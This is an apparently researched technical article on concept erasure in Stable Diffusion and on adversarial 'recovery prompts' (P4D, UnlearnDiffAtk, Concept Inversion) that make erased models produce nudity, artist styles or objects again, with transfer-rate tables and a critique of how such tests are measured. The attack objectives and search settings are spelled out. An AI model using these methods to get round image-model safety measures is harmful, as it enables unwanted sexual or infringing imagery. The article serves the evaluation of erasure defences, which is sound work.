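# Transfer of Recovery Prompts Across Concept Erasure Methods

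## How image models are made to drop a concept, and how prompts bring it back

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image model so that it stops producing a particular concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object, a person's likeness or sexual imagery. The first methods appeared in 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Researchers then found that a string of ordinary vocabulary tokens, called a recovery prompt, could make an erased model produce the concept again. A recovery prompt optimised against one erased model often works on models erased with other methods. Researchers call this transfer, and it is evidence about what the erasure methods leave in place.

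Erasure is an alternative to two older methods. A developer can filter the output, but anyone who has the code and weights can switch the filter off. A developer can also retrain the model on filtered images, but this takes a great deal of computation and works only in part. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours. In the paper's test of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Erasure changes a model that is already trained, which takes far less computation. Studies of erasure usually use version 1.4 as the original model.

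### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser, which uses those vectors to form a compressed image, and an image decoder, which expands the result into pixels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods first by how they compute the change to the model and then by which component they change.

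A tokeniser splits a prompt such as "a painting of a harbour" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a lookup table supplies one vector for each token, called the token embedding. The text encoder processes the whole sequence of embeddings and returns one vector per position, which also carries information about earlier tokens. In the first Stable Diffusion series, the encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, the model card for version 1.1, describes it as fixed and pretrained. The developers trained the denoiser without changing the encoder.

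The denoiser works in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. They then added random noise $\epsilon$ to latents and trained the denoiser to predict the noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the time step $t$ and the text vectors $c$:

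$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\right]$$

To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, commonly over about fifty steps.

Text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. In each layer one matrix turns image features $\varphi(z_t)$ into queries, and two others turn the text vectors into keys and values:

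$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c,\qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Multiplying queries by keys gives an attention map, which has a weight for each pair of image location and token. The layer then uses these weights to sum the values. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the only matrices in the denoiser that act directly on the text vectors, so they are an obvious place to edit.

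One more ingredient matters for erasure. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Omitting $t$ for brevity:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right],\qquad s>1$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and $s$ scales that shift. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

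### Erasure by further training

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, trains a copy of the denoiser against a frozen original. Write $\theta$ for the weights in training and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. The training target for a concept $c$ is then

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

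The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. At $\eta = 1$, the default strength, the new prediction for the concept is the old one reflected through the empty-prompt prediction. The formula comes from making an image less probable the more strongly it shows the concept, $P_\theta(x) \propto P_{\theta_0}(x)/P_{\theta_0}(c|x)^\eta$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a difference of noise predictions. ESD needs no training images, since the copy generates the partly denoised latents and the frozen original supplies the targets.

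What gets erased depends on which weights are tuned. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers. With Van Gogh as the target, it removed his style when the prompt named him and barely changed other painters' styles. ESD-u tunes everything in the denoiser except cross-attention, and it also removed traces of Van Gogh from images in other artists' styles. The paper therefore recommends ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

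ESD pushes away from a concept without fixing what should replace it. Concept Ablation (CA), from Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, has the user name a replacement, the anchor concept, which is usually a broader category: "cat" for Grumpy Cat, "painting" for a Van Gogh painting. Training pulls the prediction for a target prompt $c^*$ towards the model's own prediction for the matching anchor prompt $c$:

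$$L_{\mathrm{CA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\|\mathrm{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*)\|\right]$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the anchor prediction constant during training, and $w_t$ weights the time steps. A second version of CA pairs target prompts with anchor images and uses the ordinary diffusion loss; it learned more slowly and damaged related concepts more. Kumari and colleagues also varied which weights they tuned. When they tuned only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the concept's name could bring the concept back. Tuning the key and value projections made the erasure more robust to misspellings.

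Forget-Me-Not (FMN) works on the attention maps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, add noise to reference images of the concept, look up the attention that image locations pay to the concept's tokens at positions $n$, and minimise its squared size over all the cross-attention layers:

$$L_{\mathrm{FMN}} = \sum_{a}\|a^{[n]}\|^2$$

A token that receives almost no attention contributes almost nothing to the picture. The procedure can finish in 35 optimisation steps, which take about 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating concept prompts from visual content, so a model can meet that definition while still retaining the visual content. They rejected the simpler approach of wiping the concept's token embeddings because someone could recover the concept by searching for a new embedding.

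### Erasure by solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips the training loop. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat $W_K$ and $W_V$ as linear maps and solve for replacements directly. Write the text vectors to edit as the columns of a matrix $C$, their target outputs as the columns of $V^*$, and the text vectors whose outputs should stay put as the columns of $P$. For each projection matrix the objective is

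$$\min_W\; \|WC - V^*\|_F^2 + \|(W - W^{\mathrm{old}})P\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far the edited outputs are from their targets, and the second how far the protected outputs have moved.

To erase an artist, the editor fills that artist's column of $V^*$ with the old layer's output for a neutral word such as "art". To moderate nudity, the editor uses the old output for the empty prompt. Because the objective is quadratic in $W$, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one line:

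$$W = \left(V^*C^T + W^{\mathrm{old}}PP^T\right)\left(CC^T + PP^T\right)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute. It scales to 100 artists with little loss in how well images match their captions, but not to 500. On a standard set of captions, the CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.32 for the original model to 30.08 after 100 artists were removed and 21.06 after 500.

A special case shows how the edit treats text that appears in neither $C$ nor $P$. UCE generalises TIME, an earlier method that penalises any change to $W$ with a strength $\lambda$. For a single erased vector $c$ with target $v^*$, TIME's solution sends any other text vector $e$ to

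$$We = W^{\mathrm{old}}e + \frac{c\cdot e}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,(v^* - W^{\mathrm{old}}c)$$

The output for $e$ shifts in proportion to the overlap between $e$ and $c$, so the edit does not change the layer's output for a text vector at right angles to $c$.

### Erasure by steering the sampler

Guidance-based erasure leaves every weight alone. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced, runs the denoiser a third time on a text $c_S$ that describes the unwanted content, and subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ inside the guidance bracket:

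$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \gamma\right],\qquad \gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the safety prediction by at least a threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. The paper's text describes this cap, but its printed formula has a maximum instead. SLD can omit $\gamma$ for the first several steps so that the overall composition forms without interference. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

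A negative prompt is cruder. It puts the unwanted text in the place of the empty prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\right]$$

Schramowski and colleagues compared negative prompts with SLD on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts they collected from real users. Classifiers flagged 39% of images from the unprotected model and 18% with a negative prompt. With SLD, they flagged 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% across its four settings, from weakest to strongest. The researchers conclude that negative prompts mitigate less than SLD, but in their results this is true only of the two stronger settings. They also attribute most of the remaining 9% to classifier error.

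| Method | What changes | What stays as in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention weights in the denoiser | Text encoder, rest of the denoiser, image decoder |
| ESD-u | Denoiser weights outside cross-attention | Text encoder, cross-attention, image decoder |
| CA, cross-attention version | Key and value projections | Text encoder, rest of the denoiser, image decoder |
| CA, full version | All denoiser weights | Text encoder, image decoder |
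| CA, embedding version | Text embedding in the text encoder | Rest of the text encoder, denoiser, image decoder |
| FMN | Cross-attention in the denoiser | Text encoder, rest of the denoiser, image decoder |
| UCE | Key and value projections | Text encoder, rest of the denoiser, image decoder |
| SLD | Guidance formula, with a third denoiser prediction | All weights |
| Negative prompt | Guidance formula, with the unwanted text in place of the empty prompt | All weights |

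Every method in the table keeps the original image decoder, and every method except one version of CA also keeps the whole original text encoder. Explanations of why recovery prompts transfer between methods draw on these shared components. Other researchers have since retrained the text encoder.

### Which of these methods people still test

Kim and Qi's 2025 survey listed 26 erasure methods, and more have followed, but ESD, CA and UCE are still standard test subjects. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x, CA and UCE as baselines, along with the newer RECE, which alternates closed-form edits with a search for embeddings that still produce the concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE because it needs no retraining and applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.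 *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE with sparse edits.

Researchers have also applied ESD to flow-matching models, a newer design in which the network predicts a velocity rather than the noise that Stable Diffusion v1.4 predicts. Both *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describe ESD as one of their baselines.

Results for "ESD" from two papers may concern rather different models, because papers vary in how they train and define it. The original ESD paper used 1,000 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, whereas the continual-erasure paper uses 200 updates per erasure step at $10^{-4}$. The UCE paper describes ESD-u as tuning only the cross-attention layers, but the ESD paper and *FlowErase-RL* describe it as tuning every layer except those.

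*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) still cites SLD, alongside several newer training-free guidance methods. FMN's standing is less clear. It is best known as a method to attack in the 2023 attack papers, but its central idea persists. *FlowErase-OPD* describes a baseline that combines ESD's loss with a penalty on attention to the target concept's tokens.

### How a search finds the way back

An automated search needs a number that falls as the output approaches the concept. The three search methods that later work in this field has followed, all from 2023 and 2024, compute this number from the denoiser's noise predictions and use it as their objective.

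Prompting4Debugging (P4D), by Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, keeps an original model running beside the erased one. It starts from a prompt $P$ that produces the concept in the original model and looks for a prompt $P^*$ that draws the same noise prediction from the erased model:

$$L_{\mathrm{P4D}} = \|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,P) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,P^*)\|_2^2$$

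If both models predict the same noise from the same latent, their finished images should resemble each other. P4D adjusts continuous vectors but computes the loss on the nearest vocabulary entries, so the result is text. One version composes a prompt from scratch, and another inserts new tokens into the original prompt, which makes the result easier to interpret. Chin and colleagues tested ESD, SLD and negative prompts, and report that about half of the I2P prompts these safeguards had originally handled could be turned into successful recovery prompts.

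UnlearnDiffAtk, from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not*, does without the second model. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can double as a classifier: given an image, the most probable prompt is the one under which the model predicts the added noise best. The attack takes a target image $x_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ that shows the concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model would rate most probable for it. Apart from a normalising term, that means lowering the denoising error

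$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{\mathrm{tgt},t},\,c')\|_2^2\right]$$

where $x_{\mathrm{tgt},t}$ is the encoded image with noise added. The attack alters an existing prompt by only a few tokens. It saves the cost of running an original model, though it needs a suitable image to begin with.

Concept Inversion minimises almost the same quantity over a different kind of object. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a frozen model a new word from a few pictures. They optimise a continuous vector $v$ that stands in for a word:

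$$v_* = \arg\min_v\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,v)\|_2^2\right]$$

The expectation is taken over example images of the concept, and the erased model's weights stay fixed. The team adapted the procedure where necessary for SLD and the other methods that differ from plain fine-tuning. On ten object classes, they measured how often an image classifier recognised the erased object when the prompt named it and when the prompt used the learned embedding. The original model averaged 77.9%. ESD averaged 0.2% by name and 60.1% by embedding, UCE 2.9% and 59.4%, and CA 0.04% and 45.5%. FMN went from 3.9% to 44.6%, so the objection to wiping tokens raised in the FMN paper applied to FMN too. FMN's recovery rate varied widely by object, with 93.4% for parachutes and zero for churches.

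A learned embedding has many adjustable numbers, so optimising it might write the concept into the vector instead of recovering it from the model. Pham and colleagues checked this by training two small models on handwritten digits, one of them with one digit class left out. Inversion worked significantly worse for the missing class. This supports the view that the erased models still held the concepts, although it doesn't rule out some contribution from the vector itself.

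Recovering a concept with a text prompt shows something different from recovering it with a learned embedding. Anyone can type a recovery prompt into any model that accepts text. A learned embedding need not lie near the vector of any word, so someone has to insert it into the model's own embedding table. Embeddings also range over a far larger space than prompts, so when one recovers a concept, some input vector reaches it, but there may be no string of words that does. Chin and colleagues projected their vectors onto the vocabulary partly because continuous prompts often fail to transfer between language models, and discrete ones transfer better.

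All three searches are white-box, meaning the searcher has the erased model's weights and computes gradients through them. Pham and colleagues also assume that the searcher knows the erasure method and has example images and moderately large computing power. They rule out changes to the weights, because anyone who could fine-tune the model could teach it the concept again. In a black-box search, the searcher sees only the images that a prompt returns. Black-box methods for text-to-image models existed by 2023, but Chin and colleagues say one of them takes a lot of computation because it cannot use the intermediate denoising steps. Transfer is a third option, in which the searcher runs a white-box search on a source model and then enters the resulting prompt, as plain text, into a target model whose weights they cannot access.

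## How transfer is measured

A transfer test starts with prompts that describe the erased concept. Researchers optimise them on a source model, such as ESD, keep the ones that succeed there and run those on a target model, such as SLD. A detector then decides which of the resulting images show the concept. If $A_S$ is the set of prompts that succeeded on the source model $S$, the transfer rate to the target model $T$ is

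$$R(S\to T)=\frac{|\{p\in A_S : p \text{ succeeds on } T\}|}{|A_S|}$$

Papers often report these rates in a grid of source and target models. When the source and target are the same model, the rate is 100%, because $A_S$ contains only prompts that have already succeeded on $S$. This rate doesn't measure how well the search works, since a search that succeeded on 5 prompts out of 500 would also get 100%.

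A high rate in the other cells also doesn't prove that the search found a weakness the two models share. The target might produce the concept from the unmodified prompts, or from the same prompts with random words added. A convincing test therefore also includes the target's no-attack rate on the same prompts, a random-text baseline with the same number of tries, the result on the original model, results on fresh seeds, and the number of prompts used to calculate each percentage.

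Transfer tests often appear alongside two other kinds of test, which *DSS* (2026) calls shared-prompt and model-specific evaluation. In a shared-prompt evaluation, every erased model receives the same fixed set of prompts, as in prompt replay. In a model-specific evaluation, researchers run a new search against each model, which measures white-box strength and involves no transfer.

### What goes in the denominator

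The formula above divides by the number of prompts that succeeded on the source model, but some papers divide by the number attempted. Suppose a search attempts 142 prompts and 108 succeed on the source model, including 29 that needed no attack. Of those 108, 80 also succeed on the target, including all 29. The transfer rate is then 80 out of 108, or 74%. Dividing by all 142 prompts gives 56%, and leaving the 29 out of both counts gives 51 out of 79, or 65%.

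The denominator can even change within a table. Zhang and colleagues report transfer results for UnlearnDiffAtk with ESD as the source, starting from 142 nudity prompts. Their percentages for unerased Stable Diffusion models fit a denominator of 113, which is 142 minus the 29 prompts that already worked on ESD without an attack. Their percentages for FMN fit a denominator of 142. Both denominators include prompts on which the search failed, so neither gives a transfer rate in the sense used here.

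### Filtered and unfiltered prompts

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both draw their nudity prompts from I2P but select them differently. Chin and colleagues began P4D's nudity test with 854 prompts and generated three images per prompt. They kept a prompt only if the erased model produced no unsafe image and the original model produced at least one. This left 361 prompts for ESD, 204 for SLD-Max, 112 for SLD-Strong and 209 for negative prompts.

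The filter sets the source model's no-attack rate to zero only for the images used in filtering. A prompt that produces nudity on 10% of seeds would still pass a three-image check 73% of the time, and would then have a 27% chance of failing a second three-image check on new seeds. The filter also doesn't test prompts on the target model. A prompt that ESD blocks may work unmodified on SLD-Max, so P4D's transfer tables need a separate no-attack rate for each target.

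UnlearnDiffAtk uses the same 142 prompts for every erased model, with each prompt's original seed and guidance scale. Zhang and colleagues state no rule for choosing the prompts. They write that they first confirmed that the erased models couldn't produce the unwanted images from unmodified prompts, but their results contradict this, with no-attack rates on nudity of 20.42% for ESD, 33.10% for SLD and 88.03% for FMN. The fixed set still lets readers see how much of each model's failure rate comes from the attack.

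| | P4D on ESD | UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 361, after filtering | 142, the same for every model |
| No-attack rate | Zero, because of the filter | 20.42% |
| Text that the search changes | 16 new tokens, or one new token after every three original ones | Five tokens placed before the original prompt |
| Random-text baseline | 0.95% for new prompts, 14.13% for inserted tokens | 57.75% |
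| Optimised text | 50.65% for new prompts, 47.19% for inserted tokens | 76.05% |

### How much random text achieves

UnlearnDiffAtk's white-box results on ESD show why the baselines matter. Of the 142 prompts, 29 (20.42%) succeeded unmodified. Adding random text, with up to 40 tries, raised this to 82 (57.75%), and optimised text raised it to 108 (76.05%).

Zhang and colleagues count prompts that needed no attack as successes for the optimised attack. If they count them for random text too, the optimised attack succeeded on 79 more prompts than the unmodified text did, and random text succeeded on 53 more. Random text therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain with no information from the model's gradients. If all 113 remaining prompts were equally susceptible and the tries were independent, a 1.6% chance of success per try would be enough to recover 53 of them in 40 tries each.

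Optimisation still helped, recovering 26 more prompts with the same budget. But a transfer test that used only optimised prompts couldn't show whether their success on the target model came from the optimisation. The matching control is to take the random additions that succeed on the source model and run them on the target too. If they transfer as often as the optimised ones, the extra text may only need to disturb the original prompt.

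P4D's random baselines are much lower, mostly because they are designed differently. Random-N replaces the original prompt with 16 random tokens, so the text usually has no connection with nudity. ESD produced nudity from 0.95% of these prompts. Random-K keeps the original text and inserts a random token after every third token, which is closer to what UnlearnDiffAtk does. Its rate was 14.13%.

Two other differences probably explain much of the remaining gap. Chin and colleagues describe one random draw per prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 tries. P4D's filter also removed prompts that ESD failed on without an attack, which account for 29 of the 82 successes for random text in UnlearnDiffAtk. Without them, random text succeeded on 53 of the remaining 113 prompts, or 47%.

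The number of tries also affects the comparison within P4D. The search made 3,000 updates per prompt, checked the result every 50 updates and kept the prompt whose image was most similar to the original model's image. It therefore chose from about 60 candidates, while the random baseline had one. Some of the gap between 14.13% and 47.19% may come from the extra candidates. Simply shuffling the words of the original prompts sometimes worked just as well as P4D's search. In a test by Chin and colleagues, SLD-Max failed on 27.74% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 25.67% of P4D's newly composed prompts.

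### Targets that fail without an attack

FMN produced nudity from 125 of UnlearnDiffAtk's 142 unmodified prompts (88%), and from 139 after a search against FMN itself. A transfer rate of 90% from ESD to FMN would therefore barely exceed FMN's no-attack rate. A more informative test would use only the prompts that the target model blocks when they are unmodified, although for FMN that would leave only 17.

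No-attack rates depend on the concept as well as the method. For Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues found rates of 2% for ESD, 10% for FMN, 12% for CA and 62% for UCE. For four object classes, the rates ranged from 40% to 52% for FMN and from 2% to 14% for ESD. Transfer into ESD is therefore usually better evidence than transfer into FMN, and a Van Gogh prompt that works on UCE shows little unless the no-attack rate is also reported. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) reports no-attack rates for ESD, FMN, UCE and SPM, another erasure method, and tests transfer among the four, so readers can compare the transfer results with the no-attack rates.

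### Seeds and the number of images

A seed sets the sampler's starting noise, so the same prompt can succeed on one seed and fail on another. P4D optimises each prompt with the seed that I2P supplies. To test whether success depended on that seed, Chin and colleagues tried each successful prompt on ten new seeds. For newly composed prompts, an average of 7.4 of the ten seeds produced nudity on ESD, 7.7 on ESD with negative prompts, 9.6 on SLD-Max and 9.8 on SLD-Strong. For prompts with inserted tokens, the averages were 7.3, 7.4, 9.3 and 9.6, in the same order.

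Most P4D prompts are therefore not tied to one starting noise. But the ESD result also means that its source-on-source cell would fall from 100% to about 74% if each prompt got one image on a fresh seed. If every prompt had the same 74% chance, the number of successful seeds would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Chin and colleagues measured 2.8, so some prompts must be much more reliable than others. This check only covers repeated attacks on a single model, and a transfer test would need fresh seeds on the target as well.

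Zhang and colleagues tested seeds differently, by running the unmodified prompts with new seeds. They report a success rate of 14.01% on ESD, lower than the 20.42% for the original seeds. The 14.01% is the average share of successful draws for each prompt, so it can't be compared with the 57.75% for random text. Counting a prompt as successful if any of its draws worked would have given a rate at least as high, and probably much higher. They also note that a new seed breaks the pairing between each prompt and its original seed.

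The number of images generated per prompt also affects the measured success rate. P4D's test generates three images and counts a prompt as successful if any of them is unsafe. With this rule, a prompt that produces the concept on 20% of seeds would succeed 20% of the time with one image, 49% with three and 89% with ten. Other papers count images instead of prompts, as Gandikota and colleagues did in the original ESD test. *DSS* runs 1,000 released prompts on two fixed seeds each, which gives 2,000 images.

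### What the detector counts

For nudity, most of these tests use NudeNet, an image classifier that gives each image or body part a confidence score. The threshold varies by paper. P4D uses 0.45, while *TEA* (2026) uses 0.6 on most prompt sets and 0.45 on one. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false positives. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) also changes the NudeNet version and the list of body parts between benchmarks to match earlier work on each. For example, one list includes exposed buttocks and another omits them. The settings are the same within each table, but the percentages can't safely be compared across tables.

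A stricter threshold can lower or raise the transfer rate. It reduces the number of successes on the target, but it also removes weaker prompts from the source set. If the remaining prompts produce the concept more strongly, the rate may rise. For this reason, a paper should apply the same threshold to both models and report how many prompts passed on each.

Chin and colleagues had people check every image that their detectors flagged. On ESD, the checkers rejected 6.7% of the flags for P4D's newly composed prompts, 15% for Random-K and 31% for Random-N. The published success rate is consistent with a correction for these errors, since removing 6.7% of the 196 flagged prompts leaves 50.65% of 361. The ESD column in the matching transfer table is consistent with a denominator of 196, so it seems to use the uncorrected count.

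Most of a detector's flags can be wrong when the images come from random prompts. P4D's French horn classifier was almost 100% accurate on a standard set of photographs, but human checkers rejected 96.15% of its flags on images from Random-N prompts, which is consistent with 25 errors out of 26. Chin and colleagues attribute such errors to images unlike the detector's training data. Without a human check, a random baseline could therefore look stronger than it is. The checkers reviewed only flagged images, so they couldn't find recovered concepts that the detector missed.

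Some newer work replaces NudeNet. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualErase* that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images, so they used a vision-language model to judge explicit nudity instead. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* that the usual detectors and quality scores don't accurately reflect what erasure has done. They built a dataset of real and generated images to train a new content detector.

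A low score can also mislead. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns that if an erasure method makes the images collapse, the detector will flag little. A transfer test on such a model would record the collapse as a failure to transfer.

For artistic style, the measured success rate depends heavily on how researchers read the classifier's output. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier with 129 styles and counted success under two rules, one requiring Van Gogh to be the top prediction and the other requiring him to be among the top three. After an UnlearnDiffAtk search on ESD, 32% of prompts met the first rule and 76% met the second, compared with 2% and 16% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the top-one rule too strict, but the top-three rule may accept images that only loosely resemble Van Gogh's work.

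### The original model and the sample size

Running the same prompts on the original model helps explain failures. If a recovery prompt fails on both the original model and the target, it may not express the concept to either, so the failure is little evidence that erasure worked. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes this control. Unerased Stable Diffusion reproduced the target concepts from 96.1% of normal prompts and 95.0% of adversarial ones. ESD's rate rose from 26.5% on normal prompts to 66.7% on adversarial ones, and UCE's rose from 18.5% to 36.9%. Receler, a method that includes adversarial training, stayed at about 15%. Because the original model's rate was nearly the same on both sets, unintelligible prompts can't explain Receler's low rate.

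The original model's images also show how often the detector recognises a concept that hasn't been erased. In the Van Gogh test by Xiang and colleagues, the classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh for only 76% of the images the original model generated from standard prompts. An erased model that scored 76% on recovery prompts would therefore match the original model's ordinary performance.

Many of these tests use few prompts. With 142 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The margin is about 14 points with 50 prompts, which Zhang and colleagues use for Van Gogh and for each object class, and about 24 points with the 17 prompts that FMN blocks. After ESD erased the tench, a fish, UnlearnDiffAtk scored 36% and P4D scored 28%, a difference of four prompts out of 50.

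The number of prompts in a set can also overstate how varied they are. P4D's French horn set began as ten copies of one prompt with different seeds. Chin and colleagues expanded it to 305 copies by adding more seeds, and their filter kept 200. The results show how one prompt behaves across many starting noises, but not how often recovery would succeed with other descriptions of a French horn.

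## Prompts passed between fine-tuned and guidance-based models

In the P4D paper, Chin and colleagues tested how well recovery prompts transfer among four models with nudity erased. ESD is fine-tuned, and the other three (SLD-Max, SLD-Strong and Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt) are guidance-based. They took the prompts P4D found for each model and ran them on the other three. They didn't test a closed-form method such as UCE, so their results don't show whether prompts found on ESD also work on a model edited that way.

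The first table covers P4D-N, the version of the search that composes 16 new tokens from scratch.

| Found on | Tested on ESD | Tested on SLD-Max | Tested on SLD-Strong | Tested on negative-prompt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% |
| SLD-Max | 17.78% | 100% | 83.33% | 31.11% |
| SLD-Strong | 19.30% | 71.93% | 100% | 17.54% |
| Negative-prompt model | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | 100% |

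The second covers P4D-K, which keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every third one.

| Found on | Tested on ESD | Tested on SLD-Max | Tested on SLD-Strong | Tested on negative-prompt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 91.06% | 93.85% | 55.31% |
| SLD-Max | 32.56% | 100% | 81.40% | 30.23% |
| SLD-Strong | 25.00% | 45.83% | 100% | 20.83% |
| Negative-prompt model | 36.62% | 61.97% | 83.10% | 100% |

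Prompts found on ESD nearly always worked on SLD, but most prompts found on SLD failed on ESD. The results don't split neatly between fine-tuning and guidance, because the negative-prompt model is guidance-based, yet only 62.24% and 55.31% of ESD's prompts worked on it. SLD's prompts worked on it much less often. Chin and colleagues point out that prompts are hardest to transfer to ESD and the negative-prompt model, even though the two erase concepts in different ways.

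The two SLD models share all their weights and differ only in how strongly they steer. About four-fifths of the prompts found on SLD-Max worked on SLD-Strong, the weaker setting. Prompts found on ESD worked on SLD-Strong more often, at 96.94% and 93.85%, even though ESD has different weights. Similarity between the source and target therefore can't be the only factor in these rates.

### How many prompts each percentage covers

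Chin and colleagues don't give the size of each source set, but it can be estimated from the percentages. For example, 17.78%, 83.33% and 31.11% match 16, 75 and 28 prompts out of 90. By this inference, the P4D-N sets contain 196 prompts from ESD, 90 from SLD-Max, 57 from SLD-Strong and 63 from the negative-prompt model. The inferred counts for the P4D-K sets, in the same order, are 179, 86, 48 and 71. The next table gives rough 95% confidence intervals based on these counts.

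| Source and target | P4D-N successes | P4D-N interval | P4D-K successes | P4D-K interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD to SLD-Max | 186 of 196 | 91–97% | 163 of 179 | 86–94% |
| ESD to SLD-Strong | 190 of 196 | 93–99% | 168 of 179 | 89–97% |
| ESD to negative-prompt model | 122 of 196 | 55–69% | 99 of 179 | 48–62% |
| SLD-Max to ESD | 16 of 90 | 11–27% | 28 of 86 | 24–43% |
| SLD-Strong to ESD | 11 of 57 | 11–31% | 12 of 48 | 15–39% |
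| Negative-prompt model to ESD | 26 of 63 | 30–54% | 26 of 71 | 26–48% |

The gap between ESD and SLD is far too large to be chance. The gap of about 20 percentage points between ESD and the negative-prompt model is also larger than sampling error would explain. These intervals treat every prompt as independent and don't cover detector errors or differences in how the researchers built the source sets.

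### How text filters hide weaknesses from the search

When P4D searches a guidance-based model, its gradients pass through the safety guidance as well as the denoiser. Chin and colleagues call the added safety text and the correction it produces a "text filter", though it steers the image and doesn't reject prompts. They also ran the search with this filter off, then turned it back on to test the resulting prompts. The table shows the share of starting prompts that P4D turned into working recovery prompts with the filter on and off during the search.

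| Model searched | P4D-N, filter on | P4D-N, filter off | P4D-K, filter on | P4D-K, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative-prompt model | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

In all six comparisons, the search found more recovery prompts with the filter off, even though the filter was always on for the final test. Chin and colleagues suggest that the filter restricts which text the search can explore, an effect they call "information obfuscation". They compare it to obfuscated gradients in image classifiers, where a defence looks robust because it spoils the signal that an attack follows. P4D-N could defeat SLD-Strong on about a third of prompts when the filter was on during the search and on half when it was off, so a developer who searched only with the filter on would have underestimated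 the attack.

The size of the effect varies widely. Switching off the filter added 15 to 16 points for P4D-N on the two SLD models and 12 points for P4D-K on the negative-prompt model, but only 0.4 points for P4D-K on SLD-Max. The smaller gains may mean little, since other search settings also affect the success rate. For example, shortening P4D-N's prompts from 16 tokens to 8 raised its success rate on the negative-prompt model from 27.93% to 36.84%.

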